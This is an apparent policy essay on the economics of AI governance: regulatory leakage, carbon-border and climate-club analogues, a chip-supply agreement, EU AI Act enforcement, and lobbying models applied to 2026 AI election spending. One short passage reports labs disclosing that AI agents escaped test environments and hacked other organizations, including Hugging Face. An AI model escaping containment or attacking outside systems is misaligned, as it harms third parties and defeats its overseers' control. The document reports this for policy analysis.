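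Governments competing over a firm's location can also end up with rules that are too strict. Sturm describes a model in which two governments set pollution taxes before a firm decides where to build. The governments may undercut each other to attract the firm, or each may tax it so heavily that it never opens. A government has less reason to push a dangerous AI lab abroad than a polluting firm, since a catastrophe there could still harm its citizens.

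### Does regulation hand the race to rivals?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. Abiri argues that it rests on three claims: a lead gained through speed will last, rules slow companies enough to matter, and being ahead makes a country safer despite the dangers of rushing.

AI companies have used versions of this argument. In its March 2025 comments on US AI strategy, OpenAI wrote that state laws could weaken American competitiveness and national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic warned that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but because of a shortage of energy rather than safety rules. In a British government consultation on copyright, OpenAI said that companies decide where to train models partly by the clarity of the rules,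 the cost of infrastructure and the ease of compliance. These statements are evidence of what companies want from governments, but a company can gain from threatening to leave even if it plans to stay. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union over regulation, but it still operates there.

Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British technology group, in which 43 percent of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters out of the country. In its evidence, the group emphasized shortages of talent and of capital for growing companies. The survey covered founders in general, and many who consider moving never do. Abiri also cites research by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to its capital markets, bankruptcy laws, immigration policy and labor rules.

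No frontier lab seems to have moved its headquarters to escape a safety rule. This is weak evidence that strict rules don't push risk abroad, because few governments have imposed rules strict enough to make moving worthwhile. The evidence that computing moves is stronger. Chinese companies have rented data centers abroad to use chips they could not get at home, and the US government had to write a separate rule to limit this.

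Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule covers. A tax on data centers' electricity applies only where the data centers are, and Bornstein and Bedi (2026) expect in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that such a tax would encourage companies to relocate. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU that sell there. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some people read the Act's provisions as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding the law by moving themselves or their models.

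Carbon markets often reduce leakage by giving companies free permits in proportion to what they produce. A steelmaker then has a reason to pollute less per ton, but little reason to make its steel abroad. Bornstein and Bedi propose a permit system to make AI more efficient. Free permits tied to output would serve that goal better than they would slow the race, because a lab that did more computing would get more permits.

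The clearest example of a delay comes from China. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023 while they completed a security assessment. That is as long as the leader's head start in Gan's scenario, although the review delayed the product's release and not necessarily the research behind it. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. The episode supports the claim that rules can slow companies, but it contradicts the idea that American labs face an unregulated rival.

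Much of Abiri's evidence that good rules cost little comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator, for example, approved companies 40 percent faster through a special testing program than through its normal process, but that doesn't compare regulation with no regulation. IBM reported that shared standards for tracking data cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but that figure is the company's own and concerns data management, not catastrophic risk. Abiri also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. None of these examples shows what a strict safety rule would cost a frontier AI lab.

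Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last. On a popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules. But a small lead is also easier to lose, so the same figures could make a government more afraid of delay. The disagreement is about how much a brief lead matters. In an ordinary market, it might bring a few months of extra sales, but it could be decisive if the first country to finish could protect everyone from the other's mistakes, as Gan's main results assume.

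Some safety rules, however, don't slow labs down. In Gan's comparison, shifting compute from customers to safety work makes a catastrophe less likely and leaves the leader its full head start. Gan's model doesn't account for customers who might switch to foreign models. A government worried about losing the race could therefore start with such rules and watch how many customers its labs lose.

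## Market access and border measures against weaker foreign rules

A government that tightens its own safety rules cannot order a foreign lab to follow them. But it may control something that the lab or the lab's home state wants, such as customers or chips, and it can attach conditions to that access. Four measures do this, and they put the pressure in different places:

| Measure | Who can avoid it by changing | Example |
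|---|---|---|
| One rule for every product sold in a market | The foreign firm | The EU's AI Act |
| Charge at the border on products made under weaker rules | The firm, and sometimes its home state | The EU's carbon border charge |
| Trade penalty on countries outside a club | The home state | A proposed climate club |
| Denial of a key input | The home state or a particular firm | A proposed agreement on AI chips |

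A foreign lab can meet a market-access rule even if its own government does nothing. But when a club of countries penalizes trade with non-members, a careful firm in a non-member country pays as much as a careless one, and only its government can end the penalty.

### What a border charge can achieve

In the earlier quantity example, a home levy of 15 per unit had a leakage rate of 50 percent. Suppose the two firms now sell in two identical markets, one at home and one in a third country. Without a levy, each firm sells 60 units across the two markets. The levy cuts the home firm's sales to 40 and raises the foreign firm's to 70. If the home government also charges 15 on each foreign unit entering its market, the home firm's sales rise to 45. The foreign firm's sales return to 60, their level before the levy, so leakage falls to zero.

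That result depends on the size of the home market. If it were one of five identical markets, the border charge would lower leakage only from 50 to 33 percent, because most foreign sales would never cross the home border. A U.S. border charge on Chinese AI, for example, could not apply to sales in Brazil.

The example also treats every sale as equally risky. That suits steel, since each ton causes pollution, but an AI lab takes many of its risks while developing a model, before selling it. A charge on sales would slow development only by making success less profitable.

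The best-known border charge is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the carbon that producers emitted, minus any carbon price producers already paid abroad. A foreign government that taxes carbon keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe, so the charge puts some pressure on governments as well as firms.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates the most that carbon border taxes could achieve. In their model of world trade, each government picks the carbon and border taxes best for its own country. Adding the border taxes to the domestic carbon taxes lowers world emissions by a further 1.3 percent. Raising every carbon tax to the level best for the world would lower emissions by 37.6 percent, so border taxes achieve only 3.4 percent of what is possible.

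Three problems limit the effect of carbon border taxes. If the tax depends on the average emissions of a foreign industry, no single firm can lower its bill by polluting less. Industries that trade little cause more than 80 percent of the emissions from production, and a border tax has little effect on them. Border taxes also cause some leakage themselves by lowering the world price of fuel. The European mechanism may avoid the first problem because it tries to measure each firm's own emissions. A charge on AI could likewise be set separately for each lab or be the same for all Chinese labs, but a uniform charge would give no lab a reason to be more careful than the others.

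### Why a small penalty can hold a club together

Carbon prices are too low because each country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions and gets only part of the benefit. In the simplest model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), a country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage sets a carbon price a tenth as high as would be best for the world. Given the actual sizes of national economies, the average price is about 12 percent of the best one.

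Voluntary agreements do little better. As more countries join, the group's best carbon price rises, and each member gains more by leaving while the others keep charging it. If all countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable.

Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from nonmembers, whatever their carbon content. The next table shows the choice facing the United States if all other high-income countries have joined and the minimum price is $25 per ton. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

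| | Climate benefits minus costs | Effect on trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US joins | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No tariff, US stays out | +7.0 | 0 | +7.0 |
| 4 percent tariff, US joins | −1.2 | +36.7 | +35.5 |
| 4 percent tariff, US stays out | +7.0 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States gains 8.2 billion by staying out. With one, it gains 44.1 billion by joining.

A small tariff can push a country to join a club because it applies to all the goods the country sells to members. Suppose a country sells members $500 billion of goods a year, including $10 billion of steel, and would have to spend $8 billion a year to follow the club's rules. If its exporters bear the whole cost, a 25 percent charge on steel costs them $2.5 billion, and the country stays out. A 2 percent tariff on all goods costs them $10 billion, and the country joins. If the club bought only a fifth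 as much, the same tariff would cost $2 billion, and the country would stay out. A club therefore becomes harder to refuse as it grows, and it may need a few large economies to start.

The threat is also believable. Many sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, but a small tariff can benefit an importer because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. Members then have little reason to exempt a nonmember from the tariff.

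Nordhaus tested tariffs from zero to 10 percent in a model with 15 regions. No region joins without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 3 percent captures all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5 percent captures nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stay out even with a 10 percent tariff. The cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out does not, so many countries would rather pay the penalty.

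These results assume that nonmembers don't retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allow retaliation and find that the club still works. If the EU starts it alone, every country eventually joins at a carbon price of up to $36, and world emissions fall by 13.4 percent. If the EU and the United States start it together, the price can reach $53 and emissions fall by 18.6 percent. With China as a third founder, the figures are $89 and 28 percent, about two-thirds of the best possible reduction. Because everyone joins, nobody pays the penalties. But the threatened penalties are typically around 17 percent, much heavier than Nordhaus's, so the results support the idea of a club more than the claim that a very small tariff is enough.

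The same reasoning applies to the subsidy contest between two states that each value winning at 200. A state that subsidized alone gained 13.9. If other countries imposed a trade penalty of 14 on any state that subsidized, neither would subsidize, and neither would pay the penalty. But if winning were worth 2,000 to each state, a state that subsidized alone would gain 313.9, and the penalty would have to be more than 20 times as large. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power might therefore subsidize despite almost any tariff.

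### Certifying countries instead of labs

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a club of this kind for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than firms, for meeting minimum safety standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

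Each country's regulator would inspect its labs and data centers. The international organization would inspect the regulators, checking whether each country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. This would keep foreign inspectors out of the most advanced labs, whose home states would fear that secrets would leak. A country without enough experts could ask the organization to inspect its firms. Leading states might also check other countries' regulators themselves, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it assesses how well other governments oversee their airlines. If a government falls short, the agency can ban that country's airlines from the United States.

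Trager and colleagues argue that states would join to keep their access to AI markets and to protect themselves from dangerous systems built elsewhere. Poorer states would also get help with monitoring and a share of the technology's benefits.

A stronger version would require members to write the trade restrictions into their own laws to stay certified. Countries normally prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a country that refused to punish would lose its own access. The weakness is that if one large market left, others could follow.

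Some evidence suggests that certifying governments changes their laws. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks in its member countries treat those on the lists with suspicion. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. They note that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell, and a safety certificate for AI might have the same problem.

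The pressure created by the import ban would depend on its scope. A ban on foreign chatbots would cost a country like China little, since most of its exports are physical goods. A ban on any product designed using an uncertified model would be about as broad as Nordhaus's tariff, but customs officers could hardly enforce it.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Chips are easier to stop at a border. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would likewise sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an International AI Agency had found to be regulating their labs properly.

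National regulators would again deal with the labs, and the agency would check the countries. It could start by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Later it might monitor data centers remotely, without seeing what they compute, and inspect randomly chosen chips for tampering. A registry would record who owned each chip, and reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start it.

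A country would join because it needed a steady supply of chips, which go out of date too quickly for a stockpile to be of much use. Chip-making countries would also have a reason to enforce the agreement, since they would not want a "compute haven" to undercut their own rules. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips and would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to take part as suppliers.

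Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, homegrown chips and methods that need less compute. Countries without certificates might also resent being denied what others can have. Belfield replies that American export controls already create these problems, and they offer China no way to regain access by improving its safety rules.

That reply was stronger in 2024. Since then, Washington has licensed H200 sales to China without asking for any such improvement. Beijing has itself limited imports of the chips, which weakens any threat to withhold them. The threat should still work on countries that want to host large data centers but can't make the chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

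### The EU AI Act as a test

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

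The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose 15 percent of a year's European revenue to a 3 percent fine, and far more if it lost access to the market.

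So far, most leading developers have chosen to stay and cooperate. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to it.

Signing a code of practice doesn't show that a company has made its models safer. Suppose a company earns 40 a year in Europe. Extra paperwork would cost it 5, a separate European version of its model would cost 30, and a safer model for the whole world would cost 35. If paperwork satisfies the law, the company does only the paperwork. If the law requires a safer model, the company makes one just for Europe. It would make its model safer everywhere only if a separate version cost more than 35.

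Experts disagree about which case is closest to the truth. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe two arguments. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation. The other is that companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and adapting a model to each market is expensive.

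The EU would have more influence if other large markets had similar rules. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are legally binding, and none of the 20 except the EU requires developers to evaluate their models.

The first serious test of enforcement involves incidents at the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The disclosures led to an inquiry by the EU's AI Office, which Euronews reported in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, since it has a research exemption (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). By early December the Commission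 was assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

### Why AI is harder to control than carbon

If the lawyers who rely on the research exemption are right, a lab could use a dangerous model for its own research for months without breaking the Act. A border charge would not cover that model either, because the lab has not sold it. Measures that target the home state could do better. The standards Trager and colleagues suggest would require licenses to develop large models, to release them, and to run data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A state that ignored secret development could then lose its certificate, but only if someone discovered the development.

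Software also crosses borders without passing through customs. A government can still regulate the companies that sell it, the cloud providers that run it and the businesses that use it, but has much less control over someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. A tariff charged as a percentage of the price collects nothing on a free download, and regulators can't recall the copies. The best time to act is before release, when the developer's home state can still require tests. A club of states could penalize a state that didn't require them, but the penalty would only discourage later releases.

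Banning foreign open-weight models would also hurt the country that imposed the ban, because its start-ups build products on them. Nordhaus's tariff is a credible threat partly because it benefits the countries that collect it. A ban on free models would bring no such benefit, so members of an AI club would be tempted to make exceptions.

Safety is also hard to measure. Inspectors can calculate the carbon emitted in making a ton of steel, but AI danger has no agreed unit on which to base a charge. Certification needs less precision because a country either passes or fails. Inspectors can check whether it licenses large training runs, employs qualified staff and punishes violations. But a country could do all of this and still approve a dangerous model. Thresholds based on compute also become outdated as developers learn to build the same capabilities with less compute.

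Trade law gives governments the least freedom to use the measure that works best in the climate models. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid governments from favoring domestic products or those of particular countries, with exceptions for measures necessary to protect life and health, and for essential security interests. A panel judging necessity would weigh how important the goal was, how much the measure contributed to it, how much it restricted trade and whether a less restrictive alternative was available. Trager and colleagues think restrictions on AI products would probably be allowed if they reduced the danger and followed an international standard, but they consider it debatable how far existing trade law covers AI.

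A tariff on all of a country's exports is much harder to defend, because most of them have nothing to do with AI. Nordhaus proposes amending current law to allow the climate tariff and to forbid retaliation. China and the United States would both have to agree to an amendment that might be used against them. Without the amendment, a penalized state could respond with more than tariffs. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let nonmembers retaliate through trade taxes, but not by cutting off a critical input altogether, as China has done with some rare earths.

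## How lobbying shapes AI industrial policy

The governments in the earlier examples differ in how much they value winning the race, but each chooses the policy that is best for its country. Real politicians also need to win elections, and companies can help or hurt their chances. An AI company that wants a subsidy or a weaker safety rule can therefore try to change its home government's goals.

### How lobbies bid for a policy

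The standard model is Grossman and Helpman's *Protection For Sale* (1992, final version published 1994). It describes tariffs in a country too small to affect world prices, where only some industries have a lobby.

Each lobby first lets the government know how much it will contribute under every policy the government might choose. The offers can be unspoken, as long as politicians understand them. The government then chooses the policies that maximize

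G = C + aW

Here C is total contributions, W is the welfare of the whole population, and a is the weight on welfare. A government with a weight of 50 accepts a one-dollar loss in national welfare only in return for at least 50 dollars in contributions.

In equilibrium, a lobby raises its offer for each small policy change by exactly what the change is worth to its members. Suppose a slightly higher tariff is worth $3 million to an industry's owners, so they offer $3 million more for it. A government that gives national welfare 50 times the weight of contributions agrees if the higher tariff costs the country as a whole less than $60,000, or less than $600,000 if the weight is 5.

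Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, a test of the model that borrows its title, write the resulting tariff as

t / (1 + t) = [(I − αₗ) / (a + αₗ)] × (z / e)

The tariff rate is t, and z is the industry's domestic output divided by imports. I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and αₗ is the share of the population that belongs to any lobby. The import elasticity, e, is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 percent.

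An industry with high output gains more from a higher price, so it bids more for a tariff. When import demand is more elastic, a tariff is more wasteful because buyers give up more of the imports they wanted, so the government charges more for it.

Suppose 10 percent of the population belongs to a lobby, domestic output is five times imports, and the elasticity is 2. For an industry with a lobby and a welfare weight of 50, the right-hand side is (0.9 / 50.1) × 2.5, or about 0.045, which gives a tariff of about 5 percent. The weight makes a large difference:

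| | Weight of 50 | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry with a lobby | 4.7% tariff | 79% tariff |
| Industry without a lobby | 0.5% import subsidy | 4.7% import subsidy |

An industry without a lobby does worse than it would under free trade because members of other lobbies buy its products and lobby for lower prices.

### How much governments seem to care about money

Goldberg and Maggi tested the formula on 1983 data from American manufacturing industries. They measured protection by import barriers such as quotas and antidumping duties, because governments negotiate most tariffs with each other. They counted an industry as organized if its political contributions passed a threshold. Patterns of protection differed between industries with and without lobbies, as the model predicts, but the data only weakly supported one of its predictions about organized industries.

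Goldberg and Maggi estimate that welfare made up about 98 percent of the government's objective and contributions about 2 percent, a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. In an earlier version (1997), they put the ratio between 50 and 88 and called it "surprisingly high". At 50 to 1, a dollar for a lobby member counts only as much as $1.02 for anyone else. If governments really cared so little about contributions, it would be hard to explain why industries lobby them.

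The estimate is high because American import barriers were low, covering only about 13 percent of imports in an average industry. In this model, a government that gives lobbies little protection must care a great deal about welfare. But barriers can also be low because lobbies oppose each other. Carmakers that buy imported steel, for example, have a reason to fight steel tariffs, and the model leaves out purchases between industries. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) suggests that the standard test may be weaker than economists had thought.

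Newer evidence points to more favoritism. *Why is Trade Not Free?* (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2025) uses American tariffs in 2017 to estimate how much weight policy gave to different people's incomes. A dollar for someone at the 95th percentile of political favor counted as much as $1.74 for someone at the 10th. Whether a person's industry lobbied explains about a fifth of the variation, while living in a swing state explains little. Lobbying therefore seems to matter more than a weight of 50 implies, but most of the favoritism has other causes.

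### Lobbies inside two rival states

Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, model the same politics in two countries, each large enough to affect world prices. The lobbies in both countries make their offers before the governments set trade policy. Neither government can see the foreign lobbies' offers, so a lobby can't use its offer to intimidate the other country.

In a trade war, each government has two reasons to tax imports. Its lobbies pay for protection, and a tariff pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive. If a 1 percent fall in that price would make foreign sellers cut their exports by 10 percent, a government that cared only about welfare would set a tariff of 10 percent. With the lobby from the earlier example and the same ratio of output to imports, the tariff would be about 15 percent if the government's weight on welfare were 50, and 97 percent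 if it were 5.

Politics in one country also affects policy in the other. If the importing country's politicians start to care less about welfare, they raise their tariff, and the exporting country's government responds by taxing its exporters less or subsidizing them more.

Grossman and Helpman's model has many small producers and no safety rules, so applying it to AI is an inference. In the earlier quantity example, two firms sell in a third country. If each firm can make offers to its own government, each government acts as if it were maximizing *a* times its country's payoff plus its firm's profit.

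| Weight on welfare | Subsidy if only one country subsidizes | That country's payoff | Subsidy if both do | Each country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare only | 22.5 | 1,012.5 | 18 | 648 |
| 50 | 25.3 | 1,010.7 | 19.8 | 616 |
| 5 | 67.5 | 562.5 | 38.6 | 184 |

Without any subsidies, each country's payoff is 900. With a weight of 5, a country loses from its own subsidy even if its rival does nothing, because the firm persuades its government to give a far larger subsidy than the country needs. With a weight of 50, lobbying barely changes the subsidy when only one country subsidizes, but it lowers each country's payoff by 32 when both do. Rivalry between the states makes the same political influence more harmful.

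Lobbying can also help a country by making its threats more believable. If the home government puts a weight of 50 on welfare and the foreign one cares only about welfare, the foreign government expects a larger home subsidy and cuts its own from 18 to 17.4. The home country's payoff rises from 648 to 658. Grossman and Helpman describe the same paradox for tariffs, in that a government that neglects its voters may serve them well because foreigners believe it will support its industry. In the subsidy example, the benefit disappears if the government is too easy to influence, since a weight of 5 lowers the home payoff to 479.

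Safety rules are easier for lobbies to weaken. In the earlier example, where each unit causes 20 of harm in the country that makes it, two governments that cared only about welfare each charged a levy of 6. If they put a weight of 50 on welfare, they would charge 4.6. If the weight were 5, they would charge nothing, and each country's payoff would fall from 392 to 300. Competition between the states had already kept the levy low, so lobbies had little left to remove.

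### When rival governments negotiate

Politicians can also gain from a deal. In Grossman and Helpman's model of trade talks, the two governments settle on policies that are efficient for themselves, though not necessarily for their voters. They stop using tariffs to push down each other's export prices. The trade policies that remain depend on which country's industry has more political power. If the two industries are equally powerful, prices and output are the same as under free trade, because the home industry's lobbying for a higher home price offsets the foreign industry's lobbying to export more.

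The two firms' lobbying may not cancel out in talks about AI, because both would want their governments to reject a truce on subsidies. Both might also oppose a common safety rule, depending on its form. Suppose two governments want each firm in the quantity example to make 22.5 units instead of 30. If they impose a levy of 22.5 per unit, each firm's profit falls from 900 to 506. If they instead cap each firm at 22.5 units, the price rises and each firm's profit rises to 1,012.5.

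The levy and the cap slow firms equally, but firms would fight the levy and might campaign for the cap. A government that wants a common limit on AI development could therefore make it easier to pass by letting firms keep the money that scarcity brings. Customers would pay for that, and they are less politically organized than the firms.

### What AI companies want and what they can offer

An AI company can ask its government for weaker rules, cheap compute, government contracts or export licenses. Under the model, these favors should be easier to get when they are worth a lot to the company and reduce the country's welfare only slightly. Harm to foreigners makes no difference, because the government weighs contributions only against the welfare of its own country.

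In the earlier example of a model released three months early, the company gained $31 million, and its home state lost $21 million if the model helped hackers more than defenders. A government with a weight of 5 would want $105 million to allow the release. The company would pay at most $31 million, which only a government with a weight below about 1.5 would accept.

The company could spend much less by persuading officials that the model will help defenders more than hackers. The state would then expect to gain $9 million and would allow the release without a contribution. When a government cares a great deal about welfare, a company gains more from changing the government's beliefs than from contributing money.

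A company that warns of a Chinese lead in AI may be giving officials facts they lack, because it knows its own technology and often its competitors' too. The warning also pressures politicians, few of whom want voters to blame them for losing to China. NOTUS reports that Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, promised to "protect American innovation from China's economic espionage" and to support investment in AI infrastructure. A pro-industry campaign group backed him.

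A government can learn little from a warning that a company would give whether or not it was true, such as that regulation will make the country lose the AI race. It can learn more when another informed company has a reason to dispute the warning. Lobbying by companies on opposing sides may therefore improve policy even when neither side gives any money.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

American AI companies and their investors built two large campaign networks for the 2026 congressional elections. Both rely on super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers and industry leaders to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors.

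The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Meta put $45 million into its own committee to fight state AI bills and planned to put $65 million into two more (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026).

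Public First wants stronger safeguards, and much of its money comes from Anthropic. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that in February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, although the company's chief executive personally gave $1 million to the network.

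The networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his behalf, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries, the AI networks became more cautious. Just before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most they spent on such a race was in South Carolina, where they backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews. Stan reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Graham, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election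 goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million.

Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost. But most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites.

The results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. Some of the ads hardly mentioned it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called Gober, the Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Democrats also had a good year, winning control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their success to anger about AI data centers, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

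### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip sales

Nvidia has lobbied to be allowed to sell advanced chips to China, and Anthropic has lobbied against it. Nvidia would earn revenue from the sales, while Anthropic would face stronger Chinese rivals.

Adding a chipmaker to the earlier contest shows how closely such interests can balance. An export control that doubles the foreign lab's costs raises the home lab's expected profit by 19.4 and lowers the chipmaker's by 20.8. If the state values winning at 120, the control raises its payoff by 1.9. With a weight of 5, that gain counts as 9.7, and a chipmaker lobbying alone could offer more than that to stop the control. If the lab also lobbies, the two companies' offers almost cancel out and the control goes ahead. With a weight of 50, the control goes ahead even if only the chipmaker lobbies.

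Washington has adopted some policies that Nvidia favored and some that Anthropic favored. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally appealed to President Trump before H20 sales resumed and the H200 was approved. Anthropic called for strict controls before the November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad.

Each change had other possible causes, including the split inside the White House and the government's share of H200 revenue. Still, Huang's success is probably the clearest case of an AI company lobbying for a specific policy and getting it. His known lobbying involved access to the president rather than campaign money.

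### Whether the lobbies cancel out and the money matters

In Grossman and Helpman's model, lobbies neutralize each other completely only if every industry has one and every citizen belongs to one. AI policy is far from meeting those conditions. The Leading the Future and Public First networks oppose each other on safety rules, but most of their donors would benefit from cheap public compute, government contracts and faster approval of data centers. Nobody in either network has much reason to lobby against these policies.

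No lobby of comparable size represents only the people a catastrophe would harm. Public First argues for some of their interests, but Citation Needed, White's newsletter, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business. A rule that protects the public might pass this way if it also suits one lab, but a rule that constrained every lab equally might have no rich supporter.

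The amounts are also small. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 31 hours in the spring of 2026. At a weight of 50, $79 million would compensate politicians for policies that cost the country no more than $1.6 million. The comparison is rough, because politicians don't receive super PAC money themselves and may value an advertisement at more or less than it cost. But if Goldberg and Maggi's estimate of that weight is even close to right, the spending could not have bought a seriously harmful policy.

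Spending can understate influence, however, because a threat to fund a politician's opponent costs nothing if the politician gives in. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the power of the crypto industry's similar committees comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November defeats weakened it. The $8.1 million spent against Bores may have been meant partly as a warning to others who might write AI safety laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

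Donors can spend on safe seats to reward a member of Congress or secure a meeting, even though the money can't change who wins. This is closer to what Grossman and Helpman describe than the fight over Bores was. In July CNBC (2026) reported that AI companies and executives were betting that their spending would let them influence the AI bills Congress was developing. The members elected in November take office in January 2027, so they have not yet voted on any of those bills. Even when they do, it will be hard to tell whether the money influenced their votes or the donors chose candidates who already agreed with them.
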